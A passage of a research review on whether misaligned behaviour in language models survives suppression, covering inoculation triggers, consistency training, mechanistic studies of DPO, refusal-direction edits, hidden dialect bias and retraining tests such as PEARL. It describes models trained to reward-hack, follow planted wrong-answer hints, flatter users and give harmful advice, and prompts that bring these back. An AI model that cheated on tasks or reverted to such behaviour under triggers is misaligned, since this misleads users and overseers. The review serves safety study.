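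Jose and Stastny also tried to train the excuse into the model's weights. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. The model came to endorse this view, even under adversarial questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. They suggest that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. Another possible factor is that a model can learn to associate misbehavior with a prompt, which the tester then removes, whereas a belief in the weights remains during the test. Testing the inoculated models with the prompt restored would help show how much this matters.

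### What makes a prompt a trigger

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether a trigger forms because the training data contrasts bad examples that have a cue with good examples that don't. The test left out the good examples. Every training prompt asked for an answer between start and end tags, and every answer gave harmful advice between those tags. The table shows misaligned answers to the standard questions without and with the request for tags.

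| Model | Medical advice | Extreme sports | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% → 22.8% | 2.5% → 25.0% | 16.3% → 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% → 13.0% | 1.3% → 8.8% | 13.8% → 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% → 12.2% | 2.5% → 26.3% | 6.3% → 32.5% |

With bad medical advice, the misbehavior appeared almost entirely when the trigger was present, and adding good examples to the data made little difference. A good deal of the misbehavior from bad financial advice also appeared on ordinary prompts. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are too common in general text for the model to limit the bad advice to prompts with the trigger.

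The experiment shows that the fine-tuning data doesn't need to supply a contrast. A contrast may still be necessary, because all three models had already been through ordinary post-training, which could have supplied one by having them give good answers without the tags.

Rewording the trigger weakened it but did not disable it. Qwen's rate of misbehavior was 21.8% with the original request for tags, 11.2% with a close paraphrase and 10.0% with a vague one. In another version, the training prompts told the model to begin its reply with "it looks like a duck", and requests for openings about quacking or walking like a duck also triggered the misbehavior. Saxena concludes that the model responds to the meaning of the trigger. But each of these requests also makes the model begin its reply much as the bad training answers began, so some of the effect may come from the opening, as it does with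 prefilling. To separate the effects of the request and the opening, one could prefill the tag without asking for it, or ask for it and then start the reply without it.

Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" can bring back misbehavior after inoculation with a request for evil. Neither the prompt's meaning nor its wording explains this, so Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) examined the models' hidden states in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, with the request for evil in every training prompt. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original request.

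For a range of other system prompts, the team compared the model's activations just before it began to reply with the average activations on the inoculated training examples. The closer the match, the more the prompt tended to bring back the misbehavior, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one (1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly). Similarity between the texts of the prompts gave lower correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

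The gap was wider for models inoculated against writing in capitals. Internal similarity gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity gave −0.24 and −0.19. Some test prompts forbade capitals but shared most of their words with the original request, which probably explains the negative correlations for text similarity.

Kwon and colleagues caution that these are only correlations. Some of the test prompts asked directly for bad advice, and an obedient model would follow such a request whether or not its activations resembled those from training. The researchers also picked the network layer that gave the highest correlation, an advantage the text measure doesn't have, although they used a held-out set of prompts to choose it. If the result holds up, testers could use it to rank candidate triggers with little compute before sampling any replies. But they would need access to the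 model's activations and would have to know which training context to compare them with.

### When a change of prompt looks like a remedy

Saxena's models also illustrate an objection to how researchers measure remedies. Adding a request for tags to the medical training data cut the default rate from between 9.5% and 23.5%, depending on the model, to 1% or less, even though such a request does nothing to discourage harm. A researcher who had proposed the tags as a safety measure and tested only plain questions would have reported that they worked very well.

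The same effect can make an arbitrary fixed prompt look like inoculation. Even switching from one neutral system prompt to another can noticeably lower the measured rate of emergent misalignment. When the text of the system prompt varies, the template's marker tokens around it remain a fixed feature.

The objection applies most directly to inoculation, which deliberately changes the prompt between training and testing. It is weaker for mixing and for later alignment training. In those experiments, the plain questions differed from the insecure code as much after the remedy as before it, so a change in that difference can't explain why the default rate fell.

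The share of inoculation's benefit that comes from changing the prompt seems to vary widely. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, a random sentence gave almost no protection, while in Saxena's, an irrelevant instruction was almost fully effective. One likely reason is that the tags in Saxena's experiments also appeared in the answers, which gave the model a much stronger cue than a sentence in the prompt alone.

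Researchers can control for this by training a second model on the same answers with an unrelated fixed prompt. Only the further reduction from the real request counts as inoculation. They should also measure the wanted trait, since a remedy that merely makes everything the model learned depend on the prompt will suppress that trait too.

### Narrowing the trigger

One fix is to reword the inoculation request many times during training, so that no single phrase marks the bad data. This often restores desirable traits that a fixed request had suppressed. But in most settings it also brings back some of the unwanted trait, and with emergent misalignment it can undo most of the protection. Grant and colleagues also got better protection from one fixed request than from three.

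Stratified inoculation instead gives the model examples of where the trait should be absent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes the procedure for a set of 5,000 training examples:

1. A classifier picks out examples that are almost certainly free of the unwanted trait. As few as 250 will do.
2. The developer repeats these until they fill 1,250 of the 5,000 places.
3. The repeated examples get varied prompts: neutral ones, irrelevant facts, requests for the opposite trait and explicit instructions to ignore the inoculation request.
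4. The other 3,750 examples, including every doubtful one, keep the inoculation request.

Step 3 includes explicit negations because prompts with the opposite meaning can act as triggers. The project tested the method on five pairs of traits, such as writing in French and writing in capitals, using system prompts that resembled the request without asking for the trait. Under these prompts, the trait appeared about as rarely as in a model trained only on clean examples. Using a single neutral prompt on the clean examples helped much less than using the varied set. In the two settings with harmful advice, emergent misalignment was also lower than after ordinary inoculation.

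The main work the method requires is finding clean examples. Putting a clean example among the inoculated ones did almost no harm, but when contaminated examples ended up among the clean ones, the trait began to return on ordinary prompts. Enough of these errors could cancel the method's advantage.

The original request still triggers the trait, which is a problem if users can type it. Pairing some clean answers with the request weakens this trigger without making other prompts more dangerous. *Don't Inoculate Everything* also adds a password, a rare token that accompanies the request in the contaminated examples. The clean examples contain wrong passwords or none. The trait then appears mainly with the correct password, which a company could strip from users' messages. In some settings, however, the password alone brought back part of the trait, and anyone with the weights could supply it.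 The project tested both methods only with supervised fine-tuning.

### Training the model to ignore the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can also train against it directly. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models that they had inoculated against harmful advice. The models behaved well without the inoculation request, so the researchers first collected each model's answers to about 200 prompts without the request. They then added the request before the same prompts and trained each model to give the same answers.

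Models trained to give dangerous advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the request was restored. A single pass of consistency training reduced that rate to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it only partway, so more training alone doesn't explain all of the improvement. Dubiński and colleagues needed thousands of conversations to get a comparable result, but none of those conversations contained the trigger.

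The repair also worked on prompts that were not used in the training. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 system prompts on each kind of bad advice. Some were general, some paraphrased the request, and others only hinted at it. One example, from a forum post on the work by Gautam and Shah, is a sports professional who talks to a friend and skips the disclaimers. For extreme sports, the paraphrases and hints each produced at most 3% misaligned answers. Except under the strongest general prompt, which resembled "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the rate was at most 4% for medical advice and 2% for financial advice. A direct request could therefore still produce some misbehavior, even though paraphrases and hints rarely did.

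Consistency training copies the model's behavior from one context to another, so it helps only if the behavior in the first context is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models with four deliberately trained faults. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often each fault appeared after two kinds of consistency training. One matches the model's answers with and without the cue, as Gautam and colleagues did, and the other matches its internal activations.

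| Fault | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The last fault, sycophancy, got worse. Africa and Mani explain that these models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so the training used bad answers as its targets. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs with matched activations, while the rise with matched answers could be chance. Africa and Mani also tested five methods in which a model generates, scores or revises its own answers and then learns from them, and these tended to increase sycophancy too. Training on the model's own answers without scoring or revising them did not.

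The danger seems greatest before a model has had ordinary post-training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Gautam and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, where the danger seems lower, and their inoculated models already behaved well without the trigger.

Consistency training also had a more general side effect. The average score on StrongREJECT, the benchmark for harmful answers, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make models refuse less, which may explain part of the increase, but a developer who used consistency training to stop one trigger from working would still have to check whether the model had become more willing to help with harmful requests.

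## What internal measurements and indirect tests find after alignment training

A tester who reads only a model's replies can miss any trigger that the test prompts don't contain. Researchers have therefore looked for suppressed behavior in the network's weights and activations. They have also tested models indirectly, by asking for something that safety training did not obviously cover.

### What each measurement can show

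The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations h and converts it into a probability:

P(property) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training on labeled examples sets w and b. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. Suppose a network's output depends only on an activation h₁, while another activation, h₂, equals 1 when the text is toxic and 0 otherwise. A probe on h₂ would detect toxicity perfectly, but changing h₂ would not affect the output. The header probe of Zhang and colleagues, for example, flagged harmful text that Gemma continued to produce. A model may also use the information to behave well, since it can need to recognize an insult to avoid producing one.

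An ablation tests for influence by deleting part of the computation. For a direction d of length 1, the deletion is

h′ = h − d(d · h)

which leaves nothing along d. If the behavior changes, the deleted part mattered. If it doesn't, another part of the network may be doing the same job. In a variant called activation patching, researchers replace some of one model's activations with those of another model and see how much of the second model's behavior comes with them.

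A weight comparison measures how far training moved the parameters, but small changes can add up to a large effect. For example, if 10,000 neurons each lower the log-odds of a toxic word by 0.001, the log-odds fall by 10, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

### A thin change over an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's earlier abilities in place and adds a small change on top, which they call a wrapper. They pretrained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

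The fine-tuned models appeared to have lost the ability to count *a*, but when the learning rate was low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of it. The team searched for the neurons whose deletion helped most, but deleting so few could hardly teach a network to count. Probes could also still read the number of *a*'s from the activations. When the old ability was of little use for the new task, a higher learning rate damaged it more, so the result depends on how the fine-tuning is done.

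The team then trained language models on simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. Unlike most such work, this experiment includes a control model pretrained on stories without twists. At the lower learning rate, none of the fine-tuning methods removed much of the information about twists that a probe could read. The next table covers the method that suppressed twists most and shows what happened when the team trained those models to write twists again.

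| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models started with the same rate of twists, so a test of their default behavior could not have told them apart. The suppressed models then relearned twists faster. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per figure, so 44% against 31% would be seven stories against five. The training loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

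### How preference training reduces toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same kind of survival in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from OpenAI. They trained a probe that recognized toxic comments with 94% accuracy and used it to find vectors in the network that make toxic words more likely. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

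The toxic vectors remained after DPO, and every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 would mean the weights point in exactly the same direction). But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations, which made the toxic vectors less active. When Lee and colleagues amplified a few of the surviving toxic components, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it. Unlike the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, the change was spread across the network. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible, because it discourages large changes.

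The reversal shows that the toxic components still work. It is weaker evidence about how DPO suppressed them, because amplifying a component can override the suppression without undoing it. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly with activation patching. They set selected neurons in four pre-DPO models to their average activations after DPO, then measured the toxicity of the resulting text.

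| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four larger groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching the toxic neurons produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues had studied, and as little as 2.5% in Gemma, which suggests that DPO does not work mainly by quieting those neurons. Patching the four larger groups, which together make up about half of the neurons in these layers, reproduced most of the effect or exceeded it. In these groups, DPO reduced the activity of some neurons that make toxic words more likely and increased the activity of others that make them less likely.

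Yang and colleagues chose the four groups because their contribution to the toxic direction fell after DPO, and left out the other half, whose contribution rose. It is therefore unsurprising that patching sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did. However, a separate classifier scored the text, so the groups affect what the model writes and not only what the probe detects.

The two teams disagree more about the mechanism than about the outcome. Yang and colleagues also think that the harmful ability survives, "thinly masked", and that small disturbances anywhere in the network might bring it back, though their patching experiments don't test this last idea. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) likewise found that DPO makes small changes spread over many tokens and layers. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun,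 Yuan and colleagues (2024) report that harmful content can remain decodable from a model's earlier layers even when its reply is safe.

Methods of training on preferences differ in how they affect a model's internal representations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six. DPO and a related method, ORPO, often made preferred and rejected text harder to distinguish with a linear probe. KTO and GRPO tended to make this easier, and PPO and SimPO had little effect. Developers use all six to make models behave better, so a change in probe accuracy after training is a poor measure of how much unwanted behavior remains.

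### An edit that stays while the behavior returns

Lee and colleagues found that behavior changed greatly while the weights hardly changed. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, suppressed refusal, a safe behavior rather than the usual harmful one. They found that ordinary training brought refusal back, even though the edit that had suppressed it stayed almost intact.

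Earlier work had found a direction in models' activations that is closely tied to refusing. Glass and colleagues removed or weakened this direction by editing the models' weights. They then gave five edited models ordinary training, either supervised fine-tuning on a public set of instructions and answers or RLHF. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF |
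|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, and RLHF undid 2%. To see whether the training had simply reversed the edit, the team measured how strongly the edited weights write along the refusal direction:

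ρ = (strength after fine-tuning − strength after the edit) / (original strength − strength after the edit)

A value of 1 would mean full recovery, but no run exceeded 0.02, even those in which most of the refusals had returned. A second measure, which compares the whole weight change with the original edit, showed that fine-tuning had reversed at most 0.79% of that edit.

Fine-tuning changed the weights along the refusal direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions. Each layer's weights along the refusal direction form a pattern that determines which inputs make the layer write in that direction. The edit had erased or weakened this pattern, but the changes from fine-tuning were almost unrelated to it, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071. The models must therefore have started refusing again in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. They also did not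 check whether the original direction still controls the refusals that came back.

A developer who checked only that the edit was still in the weights would have concluded that these models could not refuse. But the models could have relearned refusal from the fine-tuning data, since about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, so the experiment does not show that the ability to refuse survived the edit. The result for SOLAR is especially unclear because the same fine-tuning raised its refusal rate from 60% to 79% even without the edit.

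The difference between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF is also hard to interpret because they used different data. The supervised examples included written refusals, but during RLHF the edited models rarely wrote a refusal that the reward could reinforce. Steering toward shorter answers, which the fine-tuning data did little to counteract, survived supervised fine-tuning better on average, though it too disappeared completely in SOLAR.

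### The Assistant among other characters

Other researchers have looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents the assistant's whole character. If post-training selects one of many characters a model can simulate, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah hypothesize, the model should still be able to produce the others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far those characters are from the assistant in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations in each role over answers to the same 240 questions. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the model's normal answers and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

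This axis closely matches the main way the roles differ. The default Assistant lies near one end, close to roles such as reviewer and consultant, while bards, ghosts and hermits lie toward the other. Adding the direction to the models' activations made them more resistant to prompts that assign them a harmful character, and subtracting it made them more likely to claim a human name and life story.

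At least part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When the team repeated the analysis on Gemma's base model, the main directions were nearly identical, though some similarity was expected because the base model was reading text written by the assistant version. The team avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which they steered two base models along the axis while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted toward therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and away from religious callings.

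Lu and colleagues then used other language models to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing. They moved away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to break their safety training. The team calls this "drift", though gradual movement is only part of what they measured. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Position therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on the conversation's length.

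Distance from the Assistant also moderately predicts harm. The team gave the models a role and a harmless question, then a harmful request. The correlation between the first reply's position and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so position explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon give more harmful answers.

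To test whether position on the axis also causes harmful replies, the team set a minimum, τ, for the activation along it:

h ← h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

where v is the axis. If τ is 5 and the activation along v falls to 2, the formula raises it by 3, and it leaves anything above 5 alone. Applied at several layers in Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability. The team picked the best setting using the same attacks, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The intervention also left about 40% of the harmful replies, which must depend on something else. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of this space but "only loosely tethers" it there. The evidence is good that other characters remain easy to reach in these models, but it doesn't show that any particular suppressed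 behavior survives.

### Looking for a fault while its trigger is absent

Internal measurements would be most useful if they could reveal a conditional fault before anyone finds its trigger. The similarity measure of Kwon and colleagues can't do this alone. In 2026, a small project on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. It tested whether those sentences would reveal misalignment while the model's replies still looked normal.

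Training on insecure code failed to produce a suitable model, so the researcher took a version of Qwen trained on bad medical advice and tried to repair it with 10,000 helpful conversations, as Dubiński and colleagues had done with GPT-4.1. For comparison, the researcher trained the ordinary Qwen model on the same conversations. This supposedly clean model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time.

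The chat template was part of the cause. When a programmer supplies no system prompt, Qwen's template inserts one that states the model's name and developer. This line appeared in all 10,000 training examples and again in the test meant to have no trigger. Without the name and developer, the misalignment rate fell to about 2%, while the original Qwen's rate was zero with or without them. The conversations may also have contained some poor advice, since earlier assistant turns came from an older dataset.

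The accident shows how easily training can create an unplanned trigger, but it left the original question unanswered. The model was misaligned even without the line, so it could not be tested for a hidden fault while behaving normally. The few activation readings were preliminary. They suggested a more person-like speaker when the line was present, but the replies had also become chattier, so the tool may have picked up their tone. A better test would vary the system prompt during training, then compare activations on trigger-free prompts between a faulty model and one trained on harmless data.

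### Stereotypes in indirect tests

Some researchers test for a suppressed tendency without measuring the model's internals. They ask the model for a judgment that might reveal the tendency, but avoid words that would make safety training relevant. Sociolinguists have long used a similar method with people, called the matched-guise test. Listeners rate speakers who say the same thing in different dialects, so a difference in the ratings reflects attitudes toward the dialect.

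Hofmann and colleagues adapted this test to language models in 2024, using pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African American and Standard American English. According to Abdullah and Orji's *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), most of the models associated the African American versions with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The same models were more favorable when the prompt named the race. Training with human feedback widened this gap. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

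Word-association tests give a similar result. Bai and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of names, such as John and Sara, and asked them to match each with words such as "professional" or "kitchen". According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), most current models that passed explicit tests of bias still made stereotyped matches. But a model can have learned a stereotype without acting on it, and asking it to divide such words between two names encourages a stereotyped answer. The method was inspired by a human test that compares how quickly people pair social groups with pleasant and unpleasant words. Psychologists dispute what that test measures, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such associations may reflect regularities in the surrounding culture more than personal prejudice.

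Abdullah and Orji repeated the dialect test with ten open models, including both base and instruction-tuned ones. They used 260 sentences in four varieties of English and asked how suitable each speaker would be as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. For each adjective they calculated

q = log-probability after the dialect version − log-probability after the standard version

If a model gives "risky" a probability of 3% after one version and 2% after the other, q is about 0.4. In all ten models, African American English and Nigerian Pidgin made negative adjectives more likely than Standard American English did. Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer, so the models did not rate Nigerian varieties lower in every case.

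The African American versions in the American comparison are real tweets, which paid annotators rewrote in standard English, so the two versions may differ in spontaneity as well as dialect. The Nigerian comparison partly avoids this problem because a language model produced both versions and two native speakers checked them. But those sentences may reflect a model's version of Nigerian English more than how people write it.

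Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three post-trained models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects grew when a model rated both versions of a tweet together. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had found when they named the race. The different labels may explain the difference, since developers have probably trained models more on statements about race than on the names of dialects. An explicit label doesn't reliably make a model give the polite answer.

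The team also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap for some traits when a model rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when the model compared two tweets. The fine-tuning had used scores from single tweets, so this looks like another case of suppression working best in the format used for training.

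The broader results fit that description less easily. Developers mostly train models not to make prejudiced statements, and the low probability a model assigns to an insult is weak evidence of how it will rate a tweet. Training may never have suppressed the covert bias. If so, finding that bias shows that the training was too narrow, not that a suppressed behavior came back. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to measure the same bias in a model before and after training aimed at it, as Kondapally and colleagues did.

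### Refusals in models trained never to refuse

If training suppresses behaviors without removing them, the same should be true of desirable behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests. Developers sometimes train "helpful-only" models to comply with every request, for example to test what a malicious user could do with one. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines several of these models and finds that some still refuse. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused some harmful requests in several tests, and a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, still declined some questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

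When a user asked about a harmful reply they had given, Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and called the reply inappropriate. The researchers saw this very often in models they had trained with simple examples of compliance, and they take it as a sign that the training was shallow. But a follow-up question also starts a new assistant turn, so the regret may be the same kind of trained response as the refusals that Zhang and colleagues brought back by inserting a header.

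The leftover refusals may not all come from safety training. The researchers also trained base models to follow instructions using only harmless math problems, with no examples of refusals. Some of these models followed instructions on other subjects but often refused harmful requests. Pretraining can evidently teach a model that assistants refuse such requests, perhaps because recent web text contains many examples. To learn how much each stage contributed to the Claude models' refusals, researchers would have to compare those models with their base models.

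Most of the existing helpful-only models did not start refusing harmful requests again when the system prompt told them to, even though they obeyed other system prompts. In inoculated models, by contrast, a request for the suppressed trait is usually its strongest trigger.

The researchers used probes for emotions such as guilt and calm to look for signs of conflict inside their own Qwen models. They compared answers to harmless questions with answers to versions that added a harmful purpose. The probes for guilt and desperation activated more on answers to the harmful versions, but generally less than those for positive states such as calm. The internal readings broadly matched the tone of the answers, and the researchers found no strong negative emotion behind a calm reply. However, the probes were trained on stories that express each emotion, so they may have been responding largely to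 the tone of the text itself.

The researchers got more consistent helpful-only models by also training them on a written description of the character they wanted. To check whether the models were still misaligned but now showed it only after a trigger, they first gave them harmful requests like those used in training, then asked questions designed to reveal a desire for power. Models that had also been trained on synthetic documents about the character became slightly more misaligned after the harmful requests, but remained much less misaligned than the other helpful-only models. An informal search for other triggers found none that worked consistently.

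## Retraining as a test, and methods that remove more

A search for triggers can always miss one. Retraining avoids this problem because it changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. A tester trains a suppressed model on examples of the behavior, or on unrelated data, and records how quickly the behavior returns. Researchers call this return reactivation. A quick return suggests that the behavior survived, but only if a model that never had it learns it more slowly from the same training.

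### Why the test needs a fresh model

Suppose a suppressed model misbehaves in 20% of its answers after retraining on 300 bad examples. If a fresh model that never had the behavior needs 3,000 examples to reach the same rate, the suppressed model needed 90% fewer examples, which is evidence that the behavior survived suppression. If the fresh model also needs only 300, the retraining may simply have taught the behavior. A tester who retrains only the suppressed model can't tell these two cases apart.

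The models should also show the behavior at the same rate before retraining, as they did when Jain and colleagues retrained models to write plot twists. A model that starts at 5% needs a smaller increase to reach a given rate than one that starts at zero.

The comparison can also make suppression look more thorough than it is. Suppression usually includes training on good behavior, which may make a model slower to learn bad behavior later, even if it never had that behavior before. A suppressed model could therefore relearn the old behavior slowly and still contain it. To check for this, a tester can give the fresh model the same suppression training before retraining both.

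Retraining on unrelated data avoids most of these difficulties, because the data can't teach the behavior. But the behavior that returns may be a tendency the original model already had, rather than the fault researchers added.

### Two faults and several remedies

He and colleagues used both kinds of retraining to compare suppression methods. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to follow hints, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In 80% of these, a hint pointed to a wrong option. The hint could be grading code, metadata, a system note or a claim that an expert had given the answer. In the training answers, the reasoning mentioned the hint partway through, included a decision to follow it and then continued like a normal attempt to solve the problem.

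For the other fault, they trained GPT-OSS-20B on the 6,000 insecure coding answers that cause emergent misalignment. The model then gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 29.5% of the time.

A developer who knows about the hints can write examples that contain a hint but still give the right answer, and the team used 1,000 of these. The misalignment from insecure code has no such obvious trigger, so the team instead used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

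They compared supervised fine-tuning on the good answers with several alternatives. Gradient ascent makes the bad answers less likely while trying to preserve other behavior. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Recovery training adapts a method from Qi and colleagues that teaches the model to recover after starting a bad answer. PEARL is the team's own method.

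The table shows hint-following results before any retraining. "Cheating again" means switching from a right answer to the planted one when a hint appears.

| Model or method | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy with hint | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
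| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Recovery training | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% | 44.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

Gradient ascent gave Qwen the lowest cheating rate in the table, but the model then got almost no hinted questions right. GRPO failed on Qwen because the samples for a prompt were too alike. If every sampled answer cheats, all get the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. One pass of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO fixed this and reduced Qwen's cheating to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints fell to 40.8%, compared with 49.7% for PEARL.

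### Training from cached bad openings

PEARL stands for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. It modifies GRPO so that the model practices escaping from replies that have already started to go wrong:

1. The faulty model writes 50 replies to each training prompt, and the program keeps those that misbehave.
2. The program cuts these replies off at random points, up to 256 tokens in for hint-following and 40 for the insecure-code fault.
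3. At each training step, the model being repaired answers the prompt from the beginning and also continues two of the bad openings, several times each.
4. The program scores only the text that the model has just written, and compares each continuation with others from the same starting point.

The comparison in step 4 uses

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is a continuation's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose the model continues a cheating opening four times, reaching the planted answer three times (reward −1) and the right answer once (reward +1). The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the successful recovery gets a score of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training makes the recovery more likely.

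Ordinary GRPO, like other safety training, gives the model little practice at recovering once suppression begins to work. PEARL gives the model openings from which it has to work out its own recovery. Recovery training uses the same openings but always follows them with a fixed sentence of regret and a prewritten answer.

### Retraining the repaired models

The team retrained the repaired hint-following models either on the examples that had taught the cheating or on 6,000 ordinary math and programming problems with written-out reasoning. These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

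| Method | Before retraining | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Recovery training | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL lasted best on this model. But the results for cheating examples don't include the original model, so it is unclear how much of the return was relearning. The original already cheated 26.1% of the time, and training on 2,000 cheating examples might have raised that rate above 35%.

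The reasoning problems contained no hints, so the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% after supervised fine-tuning is better evidence that some tendency to follow hints had survived. That tendency may have been the original model's own. The counts are also small, rising from about seven to twelve out of about 110 eligible questions, averaged over three runs.

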